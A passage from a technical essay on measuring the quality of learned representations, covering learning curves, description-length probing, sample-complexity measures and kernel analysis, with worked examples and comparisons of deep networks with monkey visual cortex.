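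Tuning cannot remove a reversal caused by scarce data, either. A loses to B with 50 examples per class because that is too few to estimate the direction of A's signal accurately. Without prior information about that direction, no penalty or other probe can do better on average than the difference of means.

Matching the noise is reasonable when one representation is noisy only because of how researchers measured it, but adding the same noise to both can itself change the ranking. With 1,000 examples per class, A leads B by 79% to 77%. If researchers add noise to every feature in both, as large as that feature's original spread, B leads by 70% to 69%, because the noise doubles the number of examples A needs to overtake B. Evaluators who match noise should therefore compare the representations at several training-set sizes, as in a loss-data curve.

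## Training-set size and measures based on learning curves

A loss-data curve plots a probe's expected loss on new data against the number of labelled training examples. Its height at $n$ examples is

$$L(\mathcal A_\phi, n)=\mathbb E\left[-\log \hat p_n(y\mid\phi(x))\right],$$

where $\mathcal A$ is the learning algorithm (the probe family, its penalty and its training procedure) and $\hat p_n$ is the probe that it produces from $n$ examples of the representation $\phi$. The average runs over new examples and over training sets of size $n$, which removes the luck of a particular sample. The loss on one example is 0 if the probe is certain and right, 1 bit if it gives even odds on two labels, and very large if it is confidently wrong.

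Whitney and colleagues use this curve to compare ways of scoring representations. An ordinary evaluation measures the curve at a single $n$, usually with accuracy in place of loss. Mutual information corresponds to the curve's height with infinitely many examples, if the probe is flexible enough. If one representation's curve is below another's everywhere, the ranking is the same at every $n$. When the curves cross, as they did for SwAV and MSN and in the Gaussian example, the ranking depends on which side of the crossing $n$ is on, and scores at a single $n$ can't show whether the curves cross.

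### A noisy copy of the label against the raw data

Whitney and colleagues illustrate crossing learning curves with an artificial task. Each input is a string of $d$ random bits, and the label is 1 if the input has an odd number of ones at the positions marked by a hidden string $s$. One representation is a copy of the label that is wrong with probability $\alpha$, and the other is the raw input.

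With the noisy copy, a learner can do no better than repeat the bit, so its accuracy is $1-\alpha$ however many examples it sees. With the raw input, every training example is a linear equation about $s$, in arithmetic where $1+1=0$. Once the training set contains $d$ independent equations, Gaussian elimination recovers $s$ and every later prediction is right. Before that, the learner can work out a new label only if the new input is a sum of inputs it has already seen, and otherwise it has to guess. For $d=20$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the expected accuracies are:

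| Training examples | Noisy copy | Raw input |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 50% |
| 20 | 90% | 81% |
| 22 | 90% | 94% |
| 25 | 90% | 99% |

The noisy copy is the better choice for someone who will only ever have ten labels. But choosing a representation by testing with ten labels is risky if the project that uses it will have a thousand.

### The area under the curve

An evaluator can avoid picking one point on the learning curve by adding up the losses along it. The sum corresponds to the length of a compressed message. Suppose Alice has the features and labels of a dataset, Bob has only the features, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a model that gives a label probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. They start without a trained model, so both train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next ones.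 Bob can repeat each training run himself, so Alice never has to send the probe's weights. This scheme is called the prequential, or online, code.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turned it into a method for evaluating representations. The name refers to the principle that the best model of some data is the one that allows the shortest description of the data and the model together. Retraining after every label would be slow, so they cut the dataset at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, roughly doubling each time up to 100%. The labels in the first block cost $\log_2 K$ bits each, where $K$ is the number of classes. A probe trained on that block then encodes the second block, a new probe trained on both encodes the third, and so on. With cuts at $t_1<\dots<t_S=n$, the total is

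$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j\mid x_j),$$

where $x_j$ is a feature vector and $\theta_i$ are the weights of the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. Apart from the coarse steps, this estimates the area under the loss-data curve from 0 to $n$.

In the parity task, an ideal learner with the raw input needs 1 bit for each label that the earlier ones do not determine. There can be at most 20 such labels, so the whole dataset takes at most 20 bits, however large it is. The noisy copy needs 0.469 bits per label, the entropy of a 10% error rate. It therefore has the shorter code up to 42 examples, although the raw input is already more accurate at 22. Description length lags behind current performance because it includes the extra bits from early mistakes.

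Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a general reason for such reversals. The total code length of a solution is roughly a fixed length for describing it plus a length per example for the errors that remain. A solution that takes longer to describe but leaves fewer errors therefore has the shorter total once the number of examples, $n$, is large enough. They tested this on images of digits in which colour, shape and a watermark were all clues to the label. As the training set grew, neural networks moved from simple clues to more complicated ones in the order predicted from the code lengths. A probe can likewise change which features it relies on as it gets more data.

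Voita and Titov's main test used ELMo, a language model with three layers. Layer 0 gives each word a fixed vector, and the other two take the context into account. The probe had to predict either a word's real part of speech or a random tag that they had assigned to each distinct word, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
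|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbit | 302 kbit |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbit | 515 kbit |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbit | 717 kbit |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real parts of speech. Each word has a fixed vector at that layer and a fixed random tag, so the vector determines the random tag, whereas a word's real part of speech can depend on the sentence. Voita and Titov treat the higher accuracy on random tags as a wrong answer, but it is better seen as a correct measure of how well the vector determines the tag. The code length also shows that the probe needed far more examples to learn the random tags, because it had to memorise them word by word.

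Code length was also more stable than accuracy. In ten versions of the layer 0 test, using probes with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units, accuracy favoured the random tags eight times and code length never did. Whether layer 1 or layer 2 had the higher accuracy depended on the random seed, but their code lengths stayed clearly different. This is good evidence that code length is robust to changes in a probe's size. But all ten settings used small neural networks with the same optimiser, so they provide little evidence about a change to a different kind of learner.

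### Fixing the loss instead of the number of examples

Accuracy at $n$ and description length up to $n$ both change when $n$ does. Whitney and colleagues propose to fix the performance that counts as solving the task, a loss of $\varepsilon$, and to measure what it costs to get there. Their simpler measure, $\varepsilon$ sample complexity, is the number of examples needed:

$$\varepsilon\text{SC}=\min\{n: L(\mathcal A_\phi,n)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

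Surplus description length (SDL) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{SDL}=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\max\left(0,\ L(\mathcal A_\phi,n)-\varepsilon\right).$$

Surplus description length counts the extra bits accumulated while the probe's loss is above the target $\varepsilon$. In the parity task with $\varepsilon=0$, the raw input has a surplus of 20 bits, which is the length of the hidden string the learner has to find. The noisy copy has an infinite surplus because the probe's loss on it never falls below 0.469 bits.

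Whitney and colleagues first define SDL with the lowest possible loss as the baseline. This version can grow without limit, as plain description length can, although they present it as bounded. In many standard models the excess loss shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and the sum of $1/n$ has no limit. Setting the baseline slightly above the lowest loss that the probe can reach makes the sum finite.

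To estimate SDL, the evaluator trains probes at 10 to 20 sizes spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, repeats each with several random subsets of the data, and adds up the areas of the rectangles above $\varepsilon$. To estimate $\varepsilon$ sample complexity, the evaluator finds the interval in which the loss first drops below $\varepsilon$, divides it into ten, and searches again inside it. The paper proves that this search works, but with $\varepsilon=0.1$, two rounds of search and 95% confidence, the proof requires about 1,340 freshly drawn training sets at each size. The experiments used four or eight random subsets of one dataset, but they tested each probe on many examples, where the proof assumes one, so the estimates are better than this comparison suggests.

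Both procedures assume that more data never increases the expected loss. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) tested a similar assumption for error rates on 72 tabular datasets in *LCDB 1.1*. The error rose significantly somewhere along 11% of the curves. When curves with other irregularities were included, the share was 5.3% for logistic regression and 5.7% for linear SVMs, barely above the 5% false-positive rate that the test allows. It was 17.0% for ridge classifiers and 27.9% for neural networks, the kind of probe that Whitney and colleagues used. Standardising the features removed most of the neural networks' irregularities. Without standardisation, a probe might reach the target at one training-set size and miss it at a larger one. The learners ran with default settings on tabular data rather than learned features, so the rates for tuned probes may be lower.

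### Handwritten digits and parts of speech

Whitney and colleagues tried the measures in 2020 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They compared the raw pixels with two learned representations. One came from a small network trained to classify the photographs in CIFAR-10. The other came from a variational autoencoder (VAE) trained on MNIST. A VAE learns to compress and reconstruct its input. The probe was a neural network with two hidden layers, and the target loss was 0.1 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

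| Measure | CIFAR features | Pixels | VAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| *With 60 examples* | | | |
| Loss | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| Description length | 123 | 147 | 94 |
| SDL | > 117 | > 141 | > 88 |
| $\varepsilon$ sample complexity | > 60 | > 60 | > 60 |
| *With 31,936 examples* | | | |
| Loss | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Description length | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |
| SDL | 261 | 1,837 | > 1,705 |
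| $\varepsilon$ sample complexity | 3,395 | 31,936 | > 31,936 |

Ranked by loss, the VAE features fell from first place to last as the training set grew. The VAE produces only 8 features, while the other two representations have 784, so the result fits the pattern of a small representation doing well with few labels and then ceasing to improve. Size may not be the only reason, since the VAE was also the only encoder trained on digits.

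At 31,936 examples, the description length was still 103 nats shorter with the VAE features than with the pixels. Encoding each further label would take about 0.03 fewer nats with the pixels, so a few thousand more examples would have reversed this ranking too.

The sample complexities are approximate, because each is the first size on the grid at which the loss was below 0.1, and the true threshold lies between that size and the next smaller one. The CIFAR features therefore needed between about 2,170 and 3,395 examples, and the pixels between about 20,400 and 31,936. Even so, the pixels needed at least six times as many examples as the features.

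The second experiment used Voita and Titov's probe to compare the ELMo layers on parts of speech. With 461 examples, layer 0 had the shortest code (885, against 1,009 for layer 1 and 1,018 for layer 2). With 474,838 examples, layer 1's code was clearly the shortest and layer 0's was the longest, at almost 1.8 times the length of layer 1's. Loss at a single size was less erratic here. Layer 1 had the lowest loss at both sizes, though only narrowly at the smaller one (0.74, against 0.75 for layer 0), and layer 0 fell from second to last. To reach a loss of 0.1, layer 1 needed 237,967 examples and layer 2 needed 474,838, while layer 0 did not reach that loss even with all the data.

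### When the answer is "not enough data"

Accuracy and description length always produce a ranking, even when every probe is still poor. With 60 digits, the pixel probe's code was longer than the 138 nats needed to encode the labels by treating all ten digits as equally likely, but both measures still ranked all three representations. Sample complexity and SDL use a target loss $\varepsilon$, so they can leave representations unranked. If the loss at the largest available size is still above $\varepsilon$, the evaluator reports the sample complexity as greater than that size and the SDL as a lower bound. Two lower bounds cannot be ranked, so to rank the representations the evaluator needs to collect more data or accept a looser target.

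A lower bound does not show whether more data would help. The VAE features may need 40,000 examples to reach 0.1, or they may have lost information that no number of examples can replace. SDL also did not strictly rank them behind the pixels at 31,936 examples, since a value above 1,705 could still be below 1,837, but the sample complexities did determine the order.

The choice of $\varepsilon$ matters as much as the choice of $n$ did. For research benchmarks, Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw inputs of the full evaluation dataset and using its validation loss as $\varepsilon$, so that the target is attainable from those inputs. For a product, they would take $\varepsilon$ from the specification. If an object detector has to be right on 80% of frames, the best representation is the one that reaches that accuracy with the fewest labels. $\varepsilon$ sample complexity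 works equally well with accuracy as the target.

But if two curves cross, the order in which they reach a target depends on the target. With $\varepsilon=0.75$ on the digits, the VAE features would have come first, because only they reached it within 60 examples. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ they came last. Fixing $\varepsilon$ is an improvement for someone who knows what performance they need and can buy more labels. For someone with a fixed number of labels, Whitney and colleagues accept that accuracy at that number may be the right measure.

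### The learner is still part of the measure

SDL and $\varepsilon$ sample complexity depend on the data distribution alone only when the learning algorithm and the target are fixed. Whitney and colleagues describe both measures without this condition, but they acknowledge in their discussion that every measure based on the learning curve depends on the algorithm, including the design of the probe.

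In the parity task, the ranking of the representations can depend on the learning algorithm. If logistic regression on the raw bits replaces Gaussian elimination, and $s$ picks out at least two positions, it fails for the same reason as the linear probe in Example 1 and can do no better than assign both labels equal probability. The loss on the raw input then stays at 1 bit per label however large the training set is, so the noisy copy is better at every training-set size and for every target it can reach. The learning curves no longer cross, even though the features are the same.

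Describing the measure as compression makes this dependence easy to miss, because the code length seems to include the probe's complexity. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the online code encodes only labels, not the probe's weights. Alice and Bob agree on the architecture, the starting weights, the optimiser and its settings before the first bit is sent, so any helpful assumptions these contain add nothing to the code length. A probe's complexity lengthens the code only to the extent that it makes the probe learn slowly.

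Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, regard dependence on the algorithm as a feature, since training procedures really do differ in how efficiently they learn from data. That is fair for their purpose, which is to measure how much a language model learns during fine-tuning. It is less comforting for someone who wants to rank encoders. They also object that SDL requires practically unlimited data and a lowest achievable loss that is often unknown. A chosen $\varepsilon$ answers the second point, and reporting lower bounds partly answers the first. Their alternative subtracts the trained model's own test loss instead:

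$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i-n\,L_{\text{test}},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ just before the model trains on it. This is always computable, but it cannot serve as a ranking of representations. A perfect copy of the label would score zero because the probe has nothing to learn, and so would pure noise.

### Description-length probing in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the online code, mostly for the reasons Voita and Titov gave. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to frozen checkpoints of trained agents, because accuracy cannot distinguish a variable easy to read from one that a probe recovers only with a lot of data. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) uses it to check whether language models represent the type of opponent they face or whether the probe learned to infer it. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos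 Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) adds a control task, on which a good probe should achieve no compression. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends considering the method alongside simple probes and random baselines.

Many of these studies report compression, the code length of uniform guessing divided by the online code length. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses this ratio to compare languages whose datasets differ in size. The ratio puts the scores on one scale but does not remove the effect of size. In the parity task, the online code for the raw input is 20 bits long in total, so its compression is 5 with 100 examples and 50 with 1,000. A fair comparison would use the same number of examples from every dataset.

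In *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, Li (2026) criticizes description-length scores more generally for mixing the information in the representation with the complexity and inductive bias of the probe. The paper's experiment concerns a related measure, how well a language model compresses its own pretraining data. The model always compressed one of two artificial datasets better, but in two of three runs, the features learned from the less compressed dataset gave higher probe accuracy on shifted test data. Most of what the model learned from the better compressed dataset was irrelevant to the task. Description-length probing is less exposed to this problem because it compresses only the task's labels.

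### Combining several learners

Whitney and colleagues suggested that future work might combine a set of algorithms instead of relying on one. Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023), in *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*, did this for the online code. They ran linear probes and neural networks with up to seven hidden layers side by side, each with many different settings. Before every label, each probe $k$ gives its forecast $p_k$, and the code uses the weighted average:

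$$L_{\text{switch}}=-\sum_{t}\log\sum_k w_{t,k}\,p_k(y_t\mid\phi(x_t)).$$

The weights $w_{t,k}$ are larger for probes that have predicted the earlier labels well, and they always leave some chance of switching to another probe. A simple probe can therefore make the predictions at first and a deeper one later.

The penalty for including more probes is small. If the weights are based on the assumption that a single probe is best throughout, the combined code is at most $\ln K$ nats longer than that of the best of $K$ probes, or 4.6 nats for 100 probes. Li and colleagues found that this simpler version did noticeably worse than switching between probes, because the best probe changes as data accumulate.

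They ranked six image encoders by their average position over 19 datasets:

| Encoder | Linear accuracy | Best neural network accuracy | Switching code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| BYOL | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| MAE | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Vision transformer trained with labels | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| SimCLR | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| ResNet-50 trained with labels | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The labelled ResNet-50 ranked third by linear accuracy but last by the switching code. By the paper's test, however, two encoders differ reliably only if their average ranks are at least 1.9 apart, and the last four were within 0.7 of each other on both measures. The safe conclusion is that all three methods rank DINO and BYOL highest.

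The same curves can show when to stop using frozen features. With a BYOL encoder on ImageNet, fine-tuning outperformed frozen features only after about 800,000 examples. On PatchCamelyon, a set of medical tissue images, a network trained from scratch outperformed the linear probe after about 150,000 examples.

Switching makes the score less dependent on any one probe, but the evaluator still chooses which probes to include. If none of them can solve parity, neither can the combination. The score also depends on the training algorithm and, in theory, on the order of the examples, though Li and colleagues found that the order caused few problems in practice. The score is based on logarithmic loss, so an evaluator interested in accuracy would need a different version.

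Evaluators can also publish the loss-data curve, which lets readers choose their own $n$ or $\varepsilon$. This takes a few dozen extra small training runs on the stored features. Whitney and colleagues needed about a minute to trace the curve once on digit data at 20 training-set sizes, and about an hour on one graphics processor to evaluate the ELMo layers precisely.

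## Kernel analysis, which measures accuracy at each level of complexity

Kernel analysis keeps the labelled examples fixed and varies the complexity of the function fitted to them, whereas a loss-data curve varies the number of examples. Here too, if one representation's curve is above the other's throughout, the ranking doesn't depend on which point is chosen. Whether the curves cross can't be determined from a score at a single regularisation strength.

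Montavon, Braun and Müller (2011), in *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks*, used the method to track how each layer of a neural network represents a task. They call a representation good if models built on it can be both simple and accurate. Cadieu and colleagues later adapted the method to compare deep networks with the visual cortex of monkeys, and their comparisons, published in 2013 and 2014, had different results.

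### From similarities to an error curve

The evaluator starts with $n$ examples, each with a feature vector $x_i$ and a label $y_i$, and takes these steps:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of examples with a Gaussian kernel of width $\sigma$. This gives an $n\times n$ kernel matrix $K$.
2. Find the eigenvectors $u_1,\dots,u_n$ of the matrix, scale them to length 1 and sort them by eigenvalue, largest first. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every example. The leading ones assign similar numbers to examples that lie close together, and later ones vary more abruptly.
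3. Keep the first $d$ eigenvectors and fit the labels with a weighted sum of them, by least squares. The eigenvectors are perpendicular to each other, so the best weight for $u_i$ is simply $u_i\cdot y$.
4. Record the remaining error, $e(d)$, and repeat for other values of $d$.
5. Repeat everything for several kernel widths $\sigma$, and keep the lowest error at each $d$.

Kernel analysis measures complexity by the number of eigenvectors, $d$. Montavon and colleagues tried three kernel widths, the 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles of the distances between pairs of examples, and found that the choice made little difference. Because the widths scale with the distances, multiplying every feature by 10 does not change the result, although it would change the result of an SVM with a fixed $C$.

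For classification, Montavon and colleagues replaced least squares with a multi-class form of logistic regression and counted the misclassified examples. They plotted two curves for each representation. One shows the error on the examples used for fitting, which is too low, and the other shows the error from two-fold cross-validation, which is too high because each fit uses only half the data. The error with unlimited data should lie between them.

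*Layer-wise analysis of deep networks with Gaussian kernels* (2010), their first paper on the method, explains why they counted eigenvectors instead of an alternative such as the support vectors of an SVM. Adding an eigenvector leaves the earlier ones in place, whereas a more complex SVM may drop support vectors that a simpler one used. The leading eigenvectors computed from a small sample are also close to those that unlimited data would give, as Braun and colleagues had proved. They had also shown that a label that varies smoothly with the features is almost entirely contained in the leading eigenvectors. Random label errors spread evenly over all the eigenvectors.

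A single number is often more convenient than a curve. Montavon and Müller (2012), in *Learning Feature Hierarchies with Centered Deep Boltzmann Machines*, average $e(d)$ over all values of $d$. Cadieu and colleagues use the area under the curve of $1-e(d)$, where higher is better.

### Four points on a rectangle

The calculation is short enough to do by hand for four points at the corners of a rectangle 2 units wide and 1 unit high, with $\sigma=1$. Corners on the same short side have a similarity of 0.61, corners on the same long side 0.14, and opposite corners 0.08. Centring the kernel removes the eigenvector that gives every point the same value. Three eigenvectors remain:

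| Eigenvector | What it separates | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ | Left corners from right corners | 1.39 |
| $u_2$ | Top corners from bottom corners | 0.45 |
| $u_3$ | One diagonal pair from the other | 0.34 |

If the labels have a mean of zero and are scaled so that $y$ has length 1, the least-squares error is

$$e(d)=1-\sum_{i=1}^{d}(u_i\cdot y)^2 .$$

Each term is the share of the label that one eigenvector explains. Four ways of labelling the points give these results:

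| Label | $e(1)$ | $e(2)$ | $e(3)$ | Average of $1-e(d)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Top or bottom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Which diagonal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| One corner against the rest | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |

The left-right label is the first eigenvector, so one component is enough to predict it. The diagonal label, which follows the rule from Example 1 that the label depends on whether two features have the same sign, is the third eigenvector, so the first two components do not help predict it. Three eigenvectors can reproduce any centred labelling of four points, so both labels end at zero error, and the final error does not show that only the left-right label is simple.

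Different error curves can also have the same average. The second and fourth labels both score 0.67, although the error drops all at once for one and gradually for the other.

With $n$ points and random labels, each eigenvector explains $1/(n-1)$ of the label on average. The error then falls in a straight line from 1 to 0, and with many points the area under $1-e(d)$ is about 0.5. A representation with no information about the label therefore scores about 0.5, not 0.

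### How networks simplify a task layer by layer

Montavon and colleagues applied the analysis to each layer of three kinds of network: a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer; the same network with unsupervised pretraining; and a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image. They trained each on 10,000 handwritten digits and on 10,000 greyscale photographs from CIFAR.

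In every case, later layers needed fewer components to reach a given error and had a lower best error. Information about the class was spread over many components of the raw pixels and gradually became concentrated in the leading components in later layers.

The networks separated the classes at different layers. On digits, the plain perceptron did this in its first layers, while the other two did it mostly in their last layers. The 2010 paper had concluded from a similar result that the best representations come from networks that separate the classes only at the end. The results on photographs do not fit that conclusion, because there the plain perceptron separated the classes only in its last layer, while the other two did so over more layers. The 2011 paper makes the weaker claim that a network's design controls how fast the solution forms.

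In the 2011 experiments, Montavon and colleagues analysed the same 10,000 images on which they had trained the network to an error of only 2.5%. This weakens the evidence, because such a network must separate those images near its output even if it has partly memorised them. Cross-validating the probe does not solve this, because the network was trained on both halves of the data. But the main finding also holds without memorisation. The 2010 experiments used 45,000 digits to train the networks and 10,000 others for the analysis, and the error still fell from layer to layer. Canatar and Pehlevan (2022), in *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, likewise found that deeper layers match the task better on both training and test data.

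The 2010 paper also tested untrained networks as a control. The first layers of a random convolutional network represented the digits slightly better than the pixels did, but a random perceptron made the representation worse with each layer. Training the perceptron to detect rotated and flipped digits made its features even worse for recognising digits.

### Monkey cortex against deep networks in 2013

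In *The Neural Representation Benchmark and its Evaluation on Brain and Machine*, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2013) used kernel analysis to compare networks with brains. They placed 49 computer-generated objects from seven categories, such as cars and faces, on unrelated backgrounds. Each object's position, size and orientation were fixed in the easiest set of images and varied widely in the hardest.

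They recorded from 168 sites in the IT cortex of two macaques and from 128 sites in V4, an area earlier in the visual pathway. Each site picked up several neurons at once, which is called a multi-unit recording. The feature for a site was its firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after an image appeared, averaged over 28 to 51 presentations. The areas under the curve were:

| Representation | Features | Easy images | Medium | Hard |
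|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT cortex | 168 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| V4 cortex | 128 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Network of Krizhevsky and colleagues (AlexNet) | 4,096 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Network of Le and colleagues | 69,696 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Network of Coates and colleagues | 90,000 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet competition the year before, scored 0.75 on the hard images, compared with 0.72 for IT. Cadieu and colleagues called this a major milestone because no earlier algorithm they had tested exceeded their estimate of IT. The easy images could not have shown this, since the highest score on them, 0.92, came from a simple three-layer model that scored only 0.53 on the hard images.

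AlexNet had 24 times as many features as the IT sample in this comparison, and unlike the recordings, its features contained no measurement noise. In an appendix, Cadieu and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores of smaller groups of sites and extended it to estimate the score of the whole area. The estimate for IT was 0.75 on the hard images, the same as AlexNet's score, and 0.91 on the medium images, where AlexNet scored 0.85. The estimate for V4 on the hard images was 0.66, up from 0.56 for the recorded sample. That is well above the score of the network of Le and colleagues, which had narrowly beaten the sample. By these estimates, no network scored higher than IT on the medium or hard images.

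Extrapolating from 168 sites to a whole brain area is risky, and the electrodes covered only small patches of cortex. An earlier version of the paper contained miscalculated scores for both brain areas and the three-layer models. The scores above are the corrected ones.

### Kernel ridge regression and the leave-one-out error

In 2014, Cadieu and colleagues changed both the measure of complexity and the measure of error. They replaced the fit on $d$ eigenvectors with kernel ridge regression, which uses all the eigenvectors but penalises complex solutions. Its weights are

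$$\Theta=(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y .$$

If $s_i$ is the eigenvalue of $u_i$, the fitted values contain a fraction $s_i/(s_i+\lambda)$ of the label's component along $u_i$. Ridge regression therefore keeps components with large eigenvalues almost whole and shrinks those with small ones, whereas the earlier method keeps or discards each component completely. A smaller $\lambda$ retains more of the components with small eigenvalues, so Cadieu and colleagues use $1/\lambda$ as the measure of complexity. The diagonal entries of a Gaussian kernel matrix are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $n$. This makes a given $\lambda$ more comparable between representations than a given $C$ in an SVM on unscaled features.

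For the error, they leave out each example in turn, fit the probe to the rest and predict the missing label. This normally takes $n$ separate fits, but for ridge regression one matrix inverse gives all the errors at once:

$$y_i-\hat y_{-i}=\frac{\Theta_i}{\left[(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\right]_{ii}} .$$

Here $\hat y_{-i}$ is the prediction for example $i$ from a probe trained without that example. The mean squared error of these predictions is $\text{looe}(\lambda)$, and the precision is $1-\text{looe}(\lambda)$. Cadieu and colleagues scale the labels so that always predicting zero gives a precision of 0 and perfect prediction gives 1. They calculate the error for each category against the rest and average it over the seven categories.

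In the four-point example, with $\sigma=1$, an uncentred kernel and almost no penalty, the left-right label has a precision of 0.80. The diagonal label has a precision of −2.33, which is far worse than always predicting zero. Under the diagonal label, the two nearest neighbours of every corner have the opposite label, so the prediction for a missing corner has the wrong sign. No kernel width or penalty can raise the diagonal label's precision above 0, yet the error on the fitted data was zero for both labels once all three eigenvectors were used.

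| Version | Measure of complexity | Error | Examples scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montavon and colleagues, 2011 | Number of eigenvectors | Share misclassified | The fitted ones, and held-out ones by cross-validation |
| Cadieu and colleagues, 2013 | Number of eigenvectors, as a share of the total | Squared error | The fitted ones |
| Cadieu and colleagues, 2014 | $1/\lambda$ | Squared error | Each one left out in turn |

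The 2014 curves flatten at the right-hand end, where held-out error would normally rise because the function is complex enough to overfit. They flatten because the evaluator chooses the best kernel width again at each $\lambda$, and when $\lambda$ becomes too small to restrain the fit, a wider kernel restrains it instead. The functions at that end are therefore simpler than $1/\lambda$ suggests.

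### Giving the networks 80 features and some noise

The 2014 comparison used only the hard images. Cadieu and colleagues tested AlexNet, a newer network by Zeiler and Fergus, and HMO, a network by Yamins and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the comparison. They reduced every representation to 80 randomly chosen features or recording sites.

They could not remove the noise from the neural recordings, so they added similar noise to the networks. First they measured how much the response to the same image varied between presentations. The standard deviation was approximately $a\mu+b$ for a mean response $\mu$, so stronger responses were noisier. Averaging over $T$ presentations divides the noise variance by $T$. They therefore replaced each network feature $s$ with

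$$\hat s=s+\text{Gaussian noise with variance }\frac{(as+b)^2}{T},$$

after rescaling the features so that their total variance with noise would match that of the recordings. They repeated this ten times with new random noise.

They also compared the networks with recordings of single neurons, using the 40 neurons that responded most consistently to a separate set of images. Each image was presented only 6 times for the single-neuron recordings, compared with 47 times for the multi-unit sites. The noise settings were $a=0.14$ and $b=0.92$ for multi-unit sites, and $a=0.76$ and $b=0.71$ for single neurons. With these settings, a feature with a value of 1 received noise with a variance of 0.024 in the multi-unit comparison and 0.36, or 15 times as much, in the single-neuron comparison.

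| Network | Against 80 multi-unit IT sites | Against 40 single IT neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Zeiler and Fergus | About equal | Better |
| AlexNet | Worse | Slightly better |
| HMO | Worse | Worse |

Only one network matched the multi-unit sample from IT, while two outperformed the single-neuron sample. AlexNet, which had beaten IT in 2013, now trailed the multi-unit sample but beat the single-neuron sample. The rankings at 80 sites stayed the same for any number of sites from 10 to 160.

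Part of the difference between single-neuron and multi-unit recordings comes from what counts as one feature. Judging by spike counts, each multi-unit site combined about four or five neurons. With 6 presentations for both, multi-unit sites did better than the same number of single neurons. When Cadieu and colleagues counted each site as five neurons, the two performed about equally, and the 40 selected neurons did better than the multi-unit sites.

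Cadieu and colleagues argue that their noise model, if anything, penalises the networks too much. When they added artificial noise to the IT recordings, performance fell faster than when they averaged over fewer real presentations. The test somewhat exaggerates this difference, because the recordings already contained the noise left after averaging over all the presentations. For example, if single-neuron responses are already averages of 6 presentations, adding the noise expected in such an average doubles the noise variance. The networks had no noise to begin with, so this doubling does not affect them. The claim that the model overpenalises them is therefore less certain than the paper suggests.

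### Which correction mattered

As a check, Cadieu and colleagues replaced kernel analysis with a linear SVM. They trained it on 80% of the images, chose $C$ by cross-validation for each representation, and tested it on the other 20%. With the features and noise matched as before, the representations ranked much as they had under kernel analysis, and again only the Zeiler and Fergus network equalled the multi-unit IT sample. The results for single neurons and for other numbers of sites were nearly identical to those from kernel analysis.

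AlexNet scored above the multi-unit IT sample in the 2013 paper but below it in the 2014 paper. The papers differed in the number of features, the noise, the measure of complexity and the measure of error, so it is not possible to tell from the two papers alone which change reversed the order. The error measure is a less likely cause, because the SVM analysis used a very different measure and gave much the same order once the features and noise were matched.

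The precision scores in the 2014 paper are more direct evidence for the effect of matching. The best network reached a precision above 0.5 with all its features and no noise, ahead of the 80 IT sites. When the networks were tested on the same measure and images with 80 noisy features, none passed 0.35, and the best one was level with the IT sites. Cadieu and colleagues write that these corrections had a dramatic effect and that earlier comparisons may have been misleading.

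They applied both corrections together, so it remains unclear how much each contributed. Just two more runs on the stored features, one with 80 noiseless features and one with noise added to the full set, would have separated their effects.

The result is also good evidence for the ordinary classifier. A linear SVM with a tuned $C$ would have led to the same conclusions as the full curves, provided the evaluator had matched the features and noise, mainly because the leading curves hardly crossed. In the multi-unit comparison, the relationship between IT and the best network was the same at every level of complexity. An evaluator can't know in advance whether the curves will cross, but one well-tuned probe is enough when they don't.

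Matching also limits the comparison to a few units of each kind, so the matched scores don't estimate how well the whole systems recognise objects. In a comparison of whole systems, people who saw each image for 100 milliseconds were right 85% of the time, compared with 77% for an SVM using a network's full features. The SVM had been trained on labelled examples from the same set of images, which the people had not studied, so the real gap was probably larger.

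### The choices that remain

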